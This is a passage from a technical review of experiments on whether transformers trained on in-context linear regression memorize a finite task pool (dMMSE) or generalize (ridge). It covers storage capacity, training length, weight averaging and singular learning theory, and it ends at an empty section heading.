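The score is 0 for a model that matches ridge and 1 for a model that matches dMMSE. A model that resembles neither can score in between, so they also reported the distances themselves. In all three settings, the models fell into two clear regions, one best described by the memorizing predictor and the other by the generalizing predictor. For a given number of training steps, models trained on larger pools were closer to the generalizing predictor. At intermediate pool sizes, more training moved models from the generalizing predictor to the memorizing one, as in the 2023 results below the threshold.

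*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* varied both the number of tasks in a pool and how alike they were. It trained 480 transformers on 10-dimensional tasks, with pools of 4 to 2,048 vectors drawn from regions of a sphere that ranged from a narrow cap to the whole sphere. Models trained on too few vectors fitted their training data but failed on new tasks, even from the same region. With many vectors from a narrow region, models solved new tasks from that region but not from the opposite side of the sphere. With enough vectors from a wide enough region, they solved new tasks from both the training region and the opposite side, even when the training region did not cover the whole sphere.

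In these experiments, whether a model generalized depended on both the number of tasks and their spread. Turnbull and Simon argue that generalization depends on how closely the pool's statistics resemble those of a Gaussian, rather than on the number of tasks itself.

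## Do models turn ridge-like because they cannot store the pool?

A network that cannot store all $M$ pool vectors cannot match dMMSE, however long it trains. Raventós and colleagues call this a natural conjecture about large pools. They could test its predictions that a larger network should memorize larger pools, and that a network of fixed size should memorize fewer tasks when each task consists of more numbers.

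### Would the pool fit in the weights?

A pool of $2^{15}$ tasks in eight dimensions consists of 262,144 numbers. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, give a formula for the number of parameters (trainable weights) in a GPT-2 network with $\ell$ layers and $h$ numbers per position, leaving out the input and output layers:

$$\ell\,(12h^2+13h)+2h.$$

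The main model in the 2023 experiments has 8 layers and a width of 128, which gives it about 1.6 million parameters, or about six for each number in the pool.

Approximate copies of the pool vectors would be enough for the network to improve on ridge. Ridge's squared error in estimating $w$ is about 0.3 after 15 pairs, so a stored copy with a squared error of 0.08 would be clearly better. Storing a standard Gaussian number with the corresponding squared error of 0.01 per number takes at least $\tfrac12\log_2 100 \approx 3.3$ bits, so the whole pool takes about 870,000 bits. Basareh and colleagues cite two earlier estimates of how much transformers store, 2 bits and 3.6 bits per parameter, which would give the main model room for 3.2 to 5.7 million bits. By this rough calculation, the pool would fit several times over at the task diversity threshold, and storage would run out only at about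 $2^{17}$ tasks or more.

The estimate of 2 bits comes from models that saw each fact about 1,000 times in training, and it fell to 1 bit with 100 repetitions. Near the threshold, the main model saw each task at least 3,900 times. But the calculation leaves out the computation needed to use the stored vectors. dMMSE compares the prompt with every pool vector, and a network has only a few layers to do this. A network could therefore store enough information about the pool and still be unable to use it.

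### Larger and smaller networks

The best evidence for a storage limit comes from a small model with 4 layers and a width of 64. Raventós and colleagues found its threshold at about $2^{11.5}$ tasks, compared with about $2^{14.5}$ for the main model. By the formula above, the small model has about 200,000 parameters. Its parameter count and threshold are both about one eighth of the main model's. When the researchers made the small model wider or deeper, its threshold rose.

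Widening the main model did not change its threshold. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters, so a threshold proportional to that number would move two steps on the grid of pool sizes, which is too much to miss. Raventós and colleagues suggest that capacity limits the small model but not the main one. They varied depth only in the small model, so the main model's threshold might still depend on its number of layers.

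They also trained a third, larger model for their experiments on dimension. At $D=8$ it had no higher threshold than the main model.

| Layers | Width | Parameters (approx.) | Threshold at $D=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 200,000 | $2^{11.5}$ |
| 8 | 128 | 1.6 million | $2^{14.5}$ |
| 12 | 256 | 9.5 million | $2^{14}$ |

The largest model, in the last row, was trained with a learning rate ten times smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. Still, its threshold was no higher, even with six times as many parameters.

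Other groups' results also suggest that the number of parameters does not fully explain why models become ridge-like. The two-layer models of Carroll and colleagues, which already resembled ridge at 362 tasks, had 2.65 million parameters, or about 900 for each number in a pool of that size. Wurgaft and colleagues, however, found more memorization in networks with wider feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

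Weight decay, a penalty that pulls the network's weights toward zero during training, also affects the threshold. Raventós and colleagues raised it over three orders of magnitude, and the main model's threshold fell with each increase. The number of parameters stayed the same, so the threshold depends on how training uses the parameters as well as on how many there are. The lower threshold did not come with better general learning. Above the threshold, the models' distance to ridge on new tasks grew with the strength of the penalty.

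### A memorizer with blurred pool vectors

A network might store all the pool vectors, but imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues built a version of dMMSE that treats each pool vector as approximate. Its prior replaces each of the $M$ points $w_m$ with a Gaussian centred on that point, with variance $\tau^2$ in every direction. All the Gaussians have the same $\tau$ and the same probability, $1/M$.

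The posterior mean for this prior follows in two steps. If the task came from the cloud around $w_m$, the best estimate is

$$\hat w_m = \Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \tfrac{1}{\tau^2}I\Big)^{-1}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top\mathbf y + \tfrac{1}{\tau^2}w_m\Big).$$

This is ridge regression with a pull toward $w_m$ instead of toward zero. The final estimate is the average of these estimates, with weights that depend on how well each cloud explains the labels:

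$$\hat w_{\text{blur}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m \hat w_m,\qquad q_m \propto \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(\mathbf y - Xw_m)^\top(\sigma^2 I+\tau^2XX^\top)^{-1}(\mathbf y - Xw_m)\Big).$$

In dMMSE, only label noise can explain a mismatch between a pool vector and the examples. Here the blur can also explain it, so the weights concentrate less on a single vector, and the estimate can move away from the pool vectors.

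In the earlier example with pool slopes of $-1$, 0.5 and 2 and a true slope of 1.2, dMMSE's estimate after ten pairs was 0.57. With a blur of $\tau^2=0.25$, the weights on 0.5 and 2 are 0.57 and 0.43, and the estimates from the clouds around those slopes are 1.14 and 1.27. Their weighted average is 1.20, slightly closer to the true slope than ridge's 1.17.

As $\tau$ goes to zero, the blurred estimator becomes dMMSE. When $\tau$ is very large, the prior is much wider than the Gaussian that produced the tasks, so it pulls estimates too weakly toward plausible values. Both extremes do badly on new tasks, and the best $\tau$ lies in between. For each pool size, the researchers used simulation to find the $\tau$ with the lowest error on new tasks. This gave the blurred estimator an advantage over the transformer, which trained only on pool tasks.

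The transformer nevertheless did better on new tasks for pools of $2^{13}$ or more tasks, so its success there cannot come from storing every pool vector with the same imprecision and otherwise following Bayes' rule. This range starts below the main model's threshold, so it includes pool sizes at which more data still moved the model toward dMMSE.

The test does not rule out other kinds of imprecise memory. A network could store some vectors more precisely than others, or leave some out. The blurred prior is also flawed because its clouds are centred on the original vectors, so blurring raises the variance of the tasks in each direction from about 1 to about $1+\tau^2$. Scaling the centres by $\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$ would keep the variance at about 1. At $\tau=1$ all the clouds would then coincide with the original Gaussian, and the estimator would be ridge. The tested version cannot become ridge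 at any width, so a network with a coarse memory with shrunken centres could also have beaten it.

### More dimensions

A pool of a given size takes up four times as much storage in 32 dimensions as in 8. If a network of fixed size could store only so many numbers, its threshold should fall as $D$ rises.

Raventós and colleagues tested this with their 12-layer model, which they chose because it was large enough to match ridge at $D=32$. They set the number of examples to $K=2D$ and raised the noise with $D$ to keep the signal-to-noise ratio fixed. The threshold rose from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks at $D=8$ to $2^{15}$ at $D=16$ and $2^{16}$ at $D=32$.

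The table compares these thresholds with the storage a pool of each size would need. The last column gives the pool size at which dMMSE would match ridge after $D$ example pairs, estimated with the earlier information formula.

| $D$ | Threshold | Numbers in the pool | Parameters per number | Pool dMMSE needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $2^{14}$ | 131,000 | 72 | $2^{16}$ |
| 16 | $2^{15}$ | 524,000 | 18 | $2^{32}$ |
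| 32 | $2^{16}$ | 2.1 million | 4.5 | $2^{64}$ |

The threshold doubled with each doubling of $D$, and the pool at the threshold contained 16 times as many numbers at $D=32$ as at $D=8$. If the network could store a pool close to the larger size, limited capacity did not set the threshold at $D=8$. This does not prove that capacity was not the limit, because a model below its threshold may have stored only part of the pool. The pool sizes tested were also widely spaced, so the threshold might have grown somewhat slower or faster than $D$.

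The pool size dMMSE needs to approximate ridge grows exponentially with $D$, so with pools of $2^{20}$ tasks, dMMSE moved away from ridge as $D$ increased. The transformer's distance to ridge on new tasks stayed about the same at every $D$ from 8 to 32. If the transformer behaved like dMMSE with a few storage errors, it should also have moved away from ridge.

The appendix to the 2023 paper lists $\sigma^2$ as 0.5, 0.707, 0.866 and 1 for $D=8$, 16, 24 and 32, but these appear to be standard deviations. The main text gives $\sigma^2=0.25$ at $D=8$, and squaring all four listed values keeps $D/\sigma^2$ at 32. Repeating the experiment with the listed values as variances would raise that ratio from 16 to 32 as $D$ grows, instead of keeping the signal-to-noise ratio fixed.

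### Storage and speed in other tasks

Experiments on other tasks show that a network can generalize even when it has room to memorize. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, trained a one-layer transformer to label an item, given a sequence that contained a copy of the item with its label. The network could copy the label from the sequence or memorize the labels of all $M$ items. As $M$ increased, it switched from memorizing to copying at about $M=10^4$.

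To test whether storage set this limit, they trained the network's feed-forward part separately on the memorization task. It could learn pools of up to 50,000 items, five times the size at which the full network switched. Memorization time grew with pool size roughly as $M^{0.7}$, while the time needed to learn copying did not depend on the pool. In large pools, the network therefore learned copying first, and once copying explained most of the labels, little error remained to drive memorization. Nguyen and Reddy add that storage limits may still matter in other settings.

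In a later study, storage did seem to matter, but only for much larger pools. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each task was a table of these probabilities for ten states, and a two-layer transformer trained on a fixed pool of tables. They found two thresholds:

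- **About 94 tasks.** Above this size, the network learned the general method before it memorized the pool. Learning speed set this threshold. When the researchers slowed the learning of the general method, without changing the architecture, the threshold roughly doubled.
- **About 7,000 tasks.** Above this size, the network should never memorize the pool. The researchers inferred this by extrapolation. The time that a network spent generalizing before it beat the general method's training loss grew so steeply with pool size that it appeared to become infinite near 7,000.

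Gibson and colleagues studied the upper threshold with a simplified network that had only the parts needed for memorizing. Removing one layer from the part that turns a recognized task into predictions lowered the threshold tenfold, while changing the depth of the part that reads the sequence made little difference. So retrieving a stored table limited the network more than recognizing the task did. This may be why a count of bits, like the one for regression above, can overestimate how large a pool a network can use.

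Limited storage capacity also cannot explain a difference between two networks of the same size trained on the same number of tasks. Turnbull and Simon fixed the pool at 256 regression tasks and found that changing only the pool's statistics could keep transformers close to ridge regression.

### Why ridge?

A network that cannot store the whole pool could still store part of it. Suppose it stores half the vectors of a pool of $M = 2^{15}$ tasks and treats the others as unknown draws from the Gaussian. Its prior gives each stored vector a probability of $1/M$ and spreads the remaining half of the probability according to that Gaussian. Averaged over the possible values of the unstored vectors, this predictor has a lower expected loss on pool tasks than ridge, because it is the posterior mean given the stored vectors and the distribution of the rest.

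Storing half the tasks would substantially reduce the error late in the prompt. Favouring a stored vector over the Gaussian takes about 14 bits of information from the examples, and 15 pairs provide nearly 22. The expected error of the last prediction would fall from ridge's 0.55 to about 0.25 on the stored tasks and stay near 0.55 on the rest.

Partial memorization of this kind does occur. In the Markov chain experiments of Gibson and colleagues, the estimated share of the pool that the network memorized began to fall at about 256 tasks and, by extrapolation, reached zero at about 5,000. A fixed storage limit would also make the share fall, but the network could still memorize the same number of tasks as the pool grew. If the share did reach zero, the network would have stopped using storage that it had used for smaller pools.

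Ridge is the best predictor for a network that stores nothing about individual pool vectors and knows only the Gaussian they came from. Some architectures can do little else. For example, linear attention, the simplified model in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024), cannot implement dMMSE. A standard transformer can, and does so for small pools. Limited storage would explain why it falls short of dMMSE on a large pool, and probably lowers the threshold in small networks. But a network that made the best use of limited storage would end up somewhere between ridge and dMMSE, and more training would move it away from ridge. Above the threshold, the models of Raventós and colleagues instead moved closer to ridge with training, even though they had room to store at least part of the pool.

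## Does a ridge-like model stay ridge-like when it is trained for longer?

A model that is close to ridge when training ends may have settled there, or it may be moving toward dMMSE too slowly to notice. Raventós and colleagues concluded from long runs and the shape of the loss that models above the threshold settle on ridge. Other groups have since seen models reach ridge and then leave it, and Wurgaft and colleagues argue that models above the threshold also drift toward dMMSE.

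### Two million steps with a small model

For the long runs, Raventós and colleagues trained their small model, whose threshold is between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, on batches of 512 sequences, first for 500,000 steps and then for two million. They tracked its distance to ridge throughout.

Below the threshold, this distance fell early in training, reached a minimum at a step called $t^*$, and then rose as the model approached dMMSE. Above the threshold, it fell throughout training in both the short and long runs, and the curves were very similar to those of models trained on a new task for every sequence. The threshold stayed between the same two pool sizes, even though the long runs used eight times the standard 128 million sequences.

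In the longer training run, the model with a pool of $2^{12}$ tasks saw about 250,000 sequences per task, as many as the model with $2^{10}$ tasks saw in the shorter run. Only the model with $2^{10}$ tasks had moved away from ridge-like behavior by that point, so a shortage of sequences per task does not explain the difference.

For pools of up to $2^{10}$ tasks, the number of steps before the model turned, $t^*$, grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$. If this pattern had continued, a model with $2^{12}$ tasks would have turned after about twice as many steps as one with $2^{10}$. With more than $2^{10}$ tasks, however, the distance to ridge was still falling at the end of the two million steps. Raventós and colleagues took this break as a sign that models on either side of the threshold learn differently, not just at different speeds.

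They note that the runs were finite and that the learning rate was decaying. It rose for 250,000 steps and then fell steadily to zero, so the model changed less and less toward the end, whatever it would have done at a higher rate. The small model's threshold also rose when they made it larger. Its switch to ridge could be permanent because it cannot store enough of the pool, and the same might not hold for larger models. They trained the main model on much less data.

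### Averaging the weights of two networks

Raventós and colleagues also tested whether models trained on large pools reach the same kind of solution as models trained on unlimited tasks. Two networks can make similar predictions with very different weights. Averaging the corresponding weights of two such networks usually produces a network that works badly. If the averaged network works about as well as the originals, the two lie in the same loss basin, a region of weights that training can cross without passing through high loss.

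For two networks with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the loss barrier is the loss of the averaged network minus the average of the two losses:

$$\text{barrier} = L\!\left(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \frac{L(\theta_1)+L(\theta_2)}{2}.$$

The researchers trained four small models at each pool size and four on unlimited tasks. All started from the same weights and saw the same inputs and noise, and only the task vectors differed. The researchers compared each finite-pool model with each unlimited-task model, which gave 16 pairs per pool size, and measured the loss on the finite-pool model's training pool. As a baseline, they used the six pairs among the unlimited-task models.

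The barriers were large with fewer than about $2^{13}$ tasks and small with more, where the weights were also closer to those of the unlimited-task models. The small barriers and closer weights are stronger evidence than similar predictions, because they suggest that the networks also compute those predictions in a similar way.

But the test describes a network after 500,000 steps, and a network that would later stop behaving like ridge could also pass it. It checks only the midpoint between two networks, so it cannot rule out a path of falling loss that leaves the basin in another direction. The barrier was also still large at a pool of $2^{12}$ tasks, which is above the threshold for this model. On the same small model, $t^*$ stops following its rule after $2^{10}$ tasks, the effect of more data reverses between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$, and the barrier becomes small at about $2^{13}$.

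### Models that reach ridge and then leave it

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, repeated the regression experiment with the same dimension and noise as the 2023 study and pools of 2 to $2^{20}$ tasks. Their default model had 12 layers and a width of 256 and trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 64, or 32 million sequences in total. They followed the loss on both pool tasks and new tasks during training and found four patterns:

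- **2 to 8 tasks.** The model never learned to solve new tasks.
- **16 to 64 tasks.** It became somewhat better at new tasks and kept that ability.
- **$2^7$ to $2^{11}$ tasks.** Its loss on new tasks fell until it matched ridge's, and then rose again. At the end of training, it was between those of ridge and dMMSE.
- **$2^{12}$ tasks or more.** It matched ridge on new tasks and stayed there.

They called the third pattern "forgetting". It was stronger in higher dimensions, and they also saw it in regression problems with more complex features. Carroll and colleagues named it transient ridge and studied it in more detail. They note that transformers that classify items can change in a similar way, first using the examples in the prompt and later relying on memorized labels.

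Carroll and colleagues' two-layer models trained on 16 to 128 tasks first came close to ridge, then ended close to dMMSE. Those trained on fewer tasks also ended close to dMMSE, but without first passing close to ridge. With 362 tasks or more, the models moved to ridge and were still there after 150,000 steps. With 182 or 256 tasks, the training loss was still falling very slowly, so those models may not have finished changing.

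The loss on new tasks reached its minimum later in training for larger pools. The minimum came at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64, 14,700 with 128 and 29,700 with 256. With 512 tasks, it came at step 34,400, less than a quarter of the way through training. Carroll and colleagues point out that the minimum does not come close to the end of training near the threshold, whereas one might expect it to if the models simply needed more time. However, they raised the learning rate over the first 50,000 steps and then kept it constant at 0.003, and the minima for all pools of up to 724 tasks came during this rise. The later increase in loss could therefore partly reflect less precise predictions at the full learning rate, rather than a move toward dMMSE.

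Carroll and colleagues also considered whether networks lose the ability to change. Hoogland and colleagues had earlier found that, in a similar model trained on unlimited tasks, many internal weights collapsed toward zero late in training. Carroll and colleagues saw signs of a similar collapse in their models, roughly when those trained on the largest pools that still showed transient ridge began to shift from ridge toward dMMSE. A network that has lost some of its weights this way may be unable to learn dMMSE afterwards, even if dMMSE would reduce its loss.

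### Comparing the paths of 24 models

A loss curve shows how well a model predicts, but not which predictor it is approaching. Carroll and colleagues therefore compared the models' behaviour directly, using a method they call joint trajectory principal component analysis.

1. They made the pools nested, so that each larger pool contained all the tasks in the smaller ones. One task was therefore in every pool.
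2. They generated 512 sequences from that shared task. Each saved version of a model made 16 predictions per sequence, or 8,192 predictions in total. This list of numbers describes the model's behaviour at that point in training.
3. They collected these lists for about 2,200 saved versions of each of 24 models, and stacked them in one table.
4. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the rows of a table vary most. They kept the first two and plotted each model's training as a curve in the resulting plane.
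5. They placed dMMSE and ridge in the same plane. The two predictors played no part in choosing the directions.

The first direction mainly tracked training progress. The second tracked the difference between dMMSE and ridge, and the third to fifth predictions in each sequence contributed most to it.

With few tasks, the curves went straight to dMMSE. As the pool grew, they bent further toward ridge before turning to dMMSE, and above the threshold pool size they went to ridge without turning. The turn from ridge toward dMMSE is therefore visible on a task from the pool, as well as in the loss on new tasks.

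The picture's two directions account for only 27.5 percent of the variation, so two points can be close in the plane and still represent quite different predictions. Even a random walk produces smooth curves with turning points under this kind of analysis. Carroll and colleagues trust the turns only because the loss on new tasks turned at the same steps. They also measured the distances to dMMSE and ridge directly, and these matched the picture on which models ended near which predictor.

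### Moving toward both predictors at once

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the conclusion that models above the threshold only become more like ridge. They trained width-64 models on regression with $D=8$, $K=32$ and a noise variance of about 0.03 for 100,000 steps. With pools of 256 and 512 tasks, the models performed well on new tasks throughout training. Their distance to ridge fell during training, as in the 2023 long runs, but their distance to dMMSE fell faster.

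The researchers measured this with the relative distance $u$, their score that runs from 0 (ridge) to 1 (dMMSE). The model's distances to ridge and dMMSE are $d_R$ and $d_M$, and the distance between the two predictors is $\Delta$.

If the distances are mean squared differences, the score has a simple geometric meaning. We can treat the model's predictions on all test prompts as one point in space, and ridge's and dMMSE's as two others. The score $u$ is how far along the line from ridge to dMMSE the model's point lies, when projected onto that line. The rest of the model's deviation is perpendicular to the line. If $E$ is its mean square, then

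$$d_R = u^2\Delta + E, \qquad d_M = (1-u)^2\Delta + E.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other cancels $E$, and solving for $u$ gives the formula for the score. The equations also show how a model can move closer to both predictors while shifting toward one of them. The numbers below are invented for illustration, with $\Delta = 1$.

| Stage of training | $u$ | $E$ | Distance to ridge | Distance to dMMSE |
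|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.31 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Late | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

The model moves toward dMMSE throughout training, but its distance to ridge falls at first because $E$ shrinks faster than $u^2\Delta$ grows. The distance rises only later, so $t^*$ is the step at which the movement toward dMMSE begins to outweigh the general improvement in the model's predictions, not the step at which the movement begins. A falling learning rate usually makes predictions more precise, which could delay $t^*$ or hide the movement entirely.

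This weakens the argument from the long runs, for which Raventós and colleagues plotted only the distance to ridge. A model whose distance to ridge is falling may be settling on ridge or slowly acquiring parts of dMMSE. Models can approach both predictors partly because the two have a lot in common. Turnbull and Simon, for example, show that dMMSE becomes a form of ridge regression when it uses only the pool's mean and covariance.

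Because $E$ cancels, the relative distance score does not measure how far a model lies from the line between the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues also set scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. The score is an average over prompts, so a model that has fully memorized a fifth of the pool and uses ridge for the rest can score the same as one that mixes a little of dMMSE into every prediction. As pools grow, $\Delta$ shrinks, so small systematic errors can change the score considerably. Most importantly, a rising score shows the direction in which a model is moving, but not that it will reach dMMSE.

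Wurgaft and colleagues think that models would probably start moving away from ridge eventually at every pool size they examined, though this could take very long training. Their regression pools had at most 4,096 tasks, and the two they single out had 256 and 512. Raventós and colleagues also found that models trained on pools of these two sizes move toward dMMSE, since both sizes are below their thresholds. The rebuttal therefore shows that a falling distance to ridge is not enough to establish a lasting switch, but it leaves open what a larger model does with $2^{15}$ tasks.

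A result from another task supports a lasting switch. Gibson and colleagues measured how long their Markov chain models took to leave the general solution. This time grew approximately as $(7000-M)^{-2}$ and appeared to become infinite near 7,000 tasks. By this formula, the time is four times longer at 4,000 tasks than at 1,000, and sixteen times longer at 5,500. Under a rule like $M^{0.47}$, by contrast, the time is finite for every pool size. The disagreement about regression is over which kind of growth is right, and runs that end before a model leaves the general solution cannot distinguish a very long time from an infinite one.

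Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their models with a theory that trades off loss against complexity. It predicts that the time to move halfway to dMMSE grows faster than linearly with $M$. This does not contradict the exponent of 0.47, because $t^*$ marks when the turn first becomes visible and the halfway point comes later. They note that the predicted time can approach infinity where the two predictors become almost identical, so even their theory allows for models that keep generalizing however long they train.

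### Does lowering the learning rate help models memorize?

With a constant learning rate, the relative distance levelled off before reaching 1 in some runs, so the model stayed between the two predictors even though dMMSE had a lower loss. This is a problem for the view that ridge is only a temporary stage, and Wurgaft and colleagues suspected that the constant learning rate was the cause. Some random search methods are more likely to find the best solution if the randomness decreases slowly, and lowering the learning rate has a similar effect in training.

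Repeating the experiments with a learning rate that decreased over time, in regression and in the urn game, brought the models closer to dMMSE in some cases. But this effect depended on details that should not matter much. In regression with $K=16$, it appeared when the learning rate rose for 500 steps before decreasing, but not when the rise lasted 5,000. Training for longer could also make the score level off again.

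In the urn game, the researchers trained models on 256 tasks for two million steps and on 512 tasks for ten million, to see whether those with larger task pools would switch to memorizing. The last two switches they observed came later than their theory predicted. Decreasing the learning rate appeared to help less as training went on.

These results make the 2023 long runs harder to interpret. Raventós and colleagues also lowered the learning rate, which should have helped their models memorize if the effect were general. However, they lowered it to zero, and a model can hardly change once the rate is close to zero. A constant rate can instead leave a model moving around a solution without settling on it. Both schedules can make a model look as though it has stopped changing for reasons unrelated to the loss.

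### Each study has its own threshold

All the experiments in the table used $D=8$, but the reported thresholds range from about 300 tasks to more than 16,000, partly because the studies define the threshold differently.

| Study | Noise variance $\sigma^2$ | Model | Training | Reported threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, main model | 0.25 | 8 layers, width 128 | 500,000 to 1 million steps, 128 to 512 million sequences | $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ tasks. Above it, more data moves models toward ridge. |
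| Raventós and colleagues, small model | 0.25 | 4 layers, width 64 | 500,000 to 2 million steps, 128 million to 1 billion sequences | $2^{11}$ to $2^{12}$ tasks, defined in the same way |
| Panwar and colleagues | 0.25 | 12 layers, width 256 | 500,000 steps, 32 million sequences | $2^{11}$ to $2^{12}$ tasks. Above it, models do not leave ridge during training. |
| Carroll and colleagues | 0.125 | 2 layers, width 512 | 150,000 steps, 154 million sequences | 256 to 362 tasks. Above it, models are close to ridge at the end. |
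| Wurgaft and colleagues | 0.03 | width 64 | 100,000 steps, 13 million sequences | No fixed value. The boundary moves to larger pools with more training. |

The studies differ in noise, model and training length, so the table cannot show how much each matters. But one comparison suggests that training length does. The model of Panwar and colleagues stayed near ridge with $2^{12}$ to $2^{14}$ tasks after 32 million sequences. The main model of Raventós and colleagues, with the same noise and at least four times as much data, was still moving away from ridge at those pool sizes as its data increased. The model of Panwar and colleagues was the larger of the two, so limited storage is unlikely to be why it stayed near ridge. More training might well have moved it toward dMMSE too.

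## Could training favour the simpler predictor even though its loss is higher?

Panwar and colleagues speculated that their models learned ridge regression first because training is biased toward simple solutions. That bias alone would not explain why some of the models later moved away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues both propose that training trades loss against complexity, with simplicity counting for more at the start and low loss counting for more later. Both groups take their formulas from Bayesian statistics, but Carroll and colleagues estimate complexity from the trained network, while Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it from the size of a compressed file.

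### Free energy

Carroll and colleagues start from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different weight settings give the same predictions, as in neural networks. The theory describes an idealized learner that is uncertain about the network's weights, not about the task in a prompt. After $n$ training sequences, this learner gives each weight setting $\theta$ a probability proportional to its prior probability times $e^{-n\ell(\theta)}$, where $\ell$ is the average loss. (In this section $n$ counts training sequences, not example pairs.)

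Ridge and dMMSE each correspond to a region of weight settings. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its total unnormalized probability, so a lower free energy means a more probable region. For large $n$ it is approximately

$$F \approx n\,\ell + \lambda \log n,$$

where $\ell$ is the lowest loss in the region and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient.

The second term measures the volume of low-loss weight settings in the region. After $n$ sequences, only settings whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum keep much probability. If the loss forms a bowl that curves upward in $d$ directions, it rises with the square of the distance from the bottom, so these settings extend about $1/\sqrt n$ in each direction. Their volume shrinks as $n^{-d/2}$, and minus the logarithm of that volume is $\tfrac d2\log n$, so an ordinary bowl has $\lambda = d/2$. If the weights can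 change in some directions without changing the loss, the settings' extent in those directions does not shrink, which makes $\lambda$ smaller. $\lambda$ therefore acts as half of an effective parameter count.

Let $\Delta\ell$ be ridge's loss minus dMMSE's, and $\Delta\lambda$ be dMMSE's coefficient minus ridge's. If the smaller terms of the formula cancel, the log-odds in favour of dMMSE are

$$n\,\Delta\ell - \Delta\lambda\,\log n.$$

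When the loss gap $\Delta\ell$ and the $\lambda$ gap $\Delta\lambda$ are both positive, ridge is more probable until the number of sequences $n$ is large enough that $n/\log n$ exceeds $\Delta\lambda/\Delta\ell$. With a loss gap of 0.01 and a $\lambda$ gap of 20, this ratio is 2,000, and the memorizing predictor becomes more probable at about 20,000 sequences.

| Loss gap | $\lambda$ gap | Ratio | Preference flips at about |
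|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 2,000 | 20,000 sequences |
| 0.005 | 20 | 4,000 | 43,000 sequences |
| 0.005 | 40 | 8,000 | 91,000 sequences |

A larger pool should delay the switch from ridge to dMMSE, because it brings dMMSE's loss closer to ridge's and gives dMMSE more vectors to store.

Carroll and colleagues use the formula to predict three patterns, which they had already seen in their 24 models. With a small pool, dMMSE has a lower loss and a lower $\lambda$ than ridge, so models should go straight to it. With an intermediate pool, dMMSE has the lower loss but the higher $\lambda$, so models should approach ridge first and later move towards dMMSE. With a large pool, that move should come so late that training ends first.

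### Measuring the complexity of a trained network

The local learning coefficient depends on the architecture, so the formulas for ridge and dMMSE do not have one. Carroll and colleagues therefore estimated it for their trained transformers, in four steps:

1. Start from the trained weights $\theta^*$.
2. Take many small gradient steps with random noise added, while a weak pull keeps the weights near $\theta^*$.
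3. Average the loss over the settings visited.
4. Subtract the loss at $\theta^*$ and multiply by a constant that reflects the strength of the noise, which they set to 30.

In a narrow bowl, the noise pushes the loss up in many directions, so the estimate is high. In a region with many flat directions, the loss rises less. Each model's estimate used eight such walks of 4,000 steps, with the first 2,500 steps of each discarded.

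For models that ended near dMMSE, the complexity estimate rose with pool size. It started below the level of a model trained on unlimited tasks, which stands in for ridge, and crossed that level at about the pool sizes where models began to approach ridge before moving away from it. For the largest pools, the estimates settled at the ridge level. These results support the claim that, as the explanation requires, dMMSE is simpler than ridge for very small pools and more complex for larger ones.

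However, the estimates for dMMSE-like models stopped rising once the pool exceeded 32 tasks. Carroll and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that the transformers may have learned only an incomplete approximation of dMMSE. The random walks had also not fully settled for some fully trained models with small pools, which are the models that should represent dMMSE.

The plateau matters because the loss on new tasks reached its minimum later and later as the pool grew beyond 32 tasks, roughly nine times later with 256 tasks than with 32. If the $\lambda$ gap did not change between those pool sizes, the loss gap would have to shrink about eightfold to explain the delay. It probably shrinks much less. Identifying a task in a pool eight times larger takes three more bits, or about one more example pair, so dMMSE loses its advantage on roughly one prediction in 16. By a rough estimate,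 the average loss gap falls by about a quarter. A $\lambda$ that grew in proportion to the pool would fit the delay much better than the measured plateau does, and one might expect such growth if each stored vector took up the same number of parameters.

Carroll and colleagues also tracked $\lambda$ during training. For some of the smaller intermediate pools, it jumped at about the step where the loss on new tasks was lowest, as expected if the network was replacing a simple solution with a complex one. For larger intermediate pools the jump was weaker or absent. Late in training $\lambda$ fell in all the models, which may have hidden any jump.

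### Gradient training is not Bayesian sampling

The formula describes a learner that considers all weight settings at once. Training instead adjusts a transformer's weights in small steps along a single path, so it can reach only the solutions on that path. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and use the formula only for qualitative predictions. They suggest that gradient training follows a similar but still unknown principle in which loss and $\lambda$ matter most.

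The two processes can differ widely. A minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction has the largest possible $\lambda$, half the number of parameters, or about 1.3 million for their two-layer model. After 154 million sequences, $\log n$ is about 19, so the complexity penalty is at most about 25 million. For a pool of 512 tasks, I roughly estimate that the gap in squared error between ridge and dMMSE, averaged over the 16 predictions, is about 1. The loss term is then about 154 million, six times the largest possible penalty. The theory strictly requires log-likelihoods instead of squared errors, and converting them would multiply the loss term by 64.

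If $n$ counts every training sequence and the network can represent dMMSE for 512 tasks, the formula therefore implies that the model should have abandoned ridge by the end of training. The actual model stayed close to ridge, so either each training sequence moved the network much less than it would have moved the idealized learner, or something else kept the network from reaching dMMSE.

The predicted switch is also too abrupt. In the example with a loss gap of 0.01 and a $\lambda$ gap of 20, the log-odds go from $-84$ at 10,000 sequences to $+94$ at 30,000, so the learner would switch from near certainty in one predictor to near certainty in the other. Carroll and colleagues' models with 182 and 256 tasks instead ended between the two.

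### A weighted average of the two predictors

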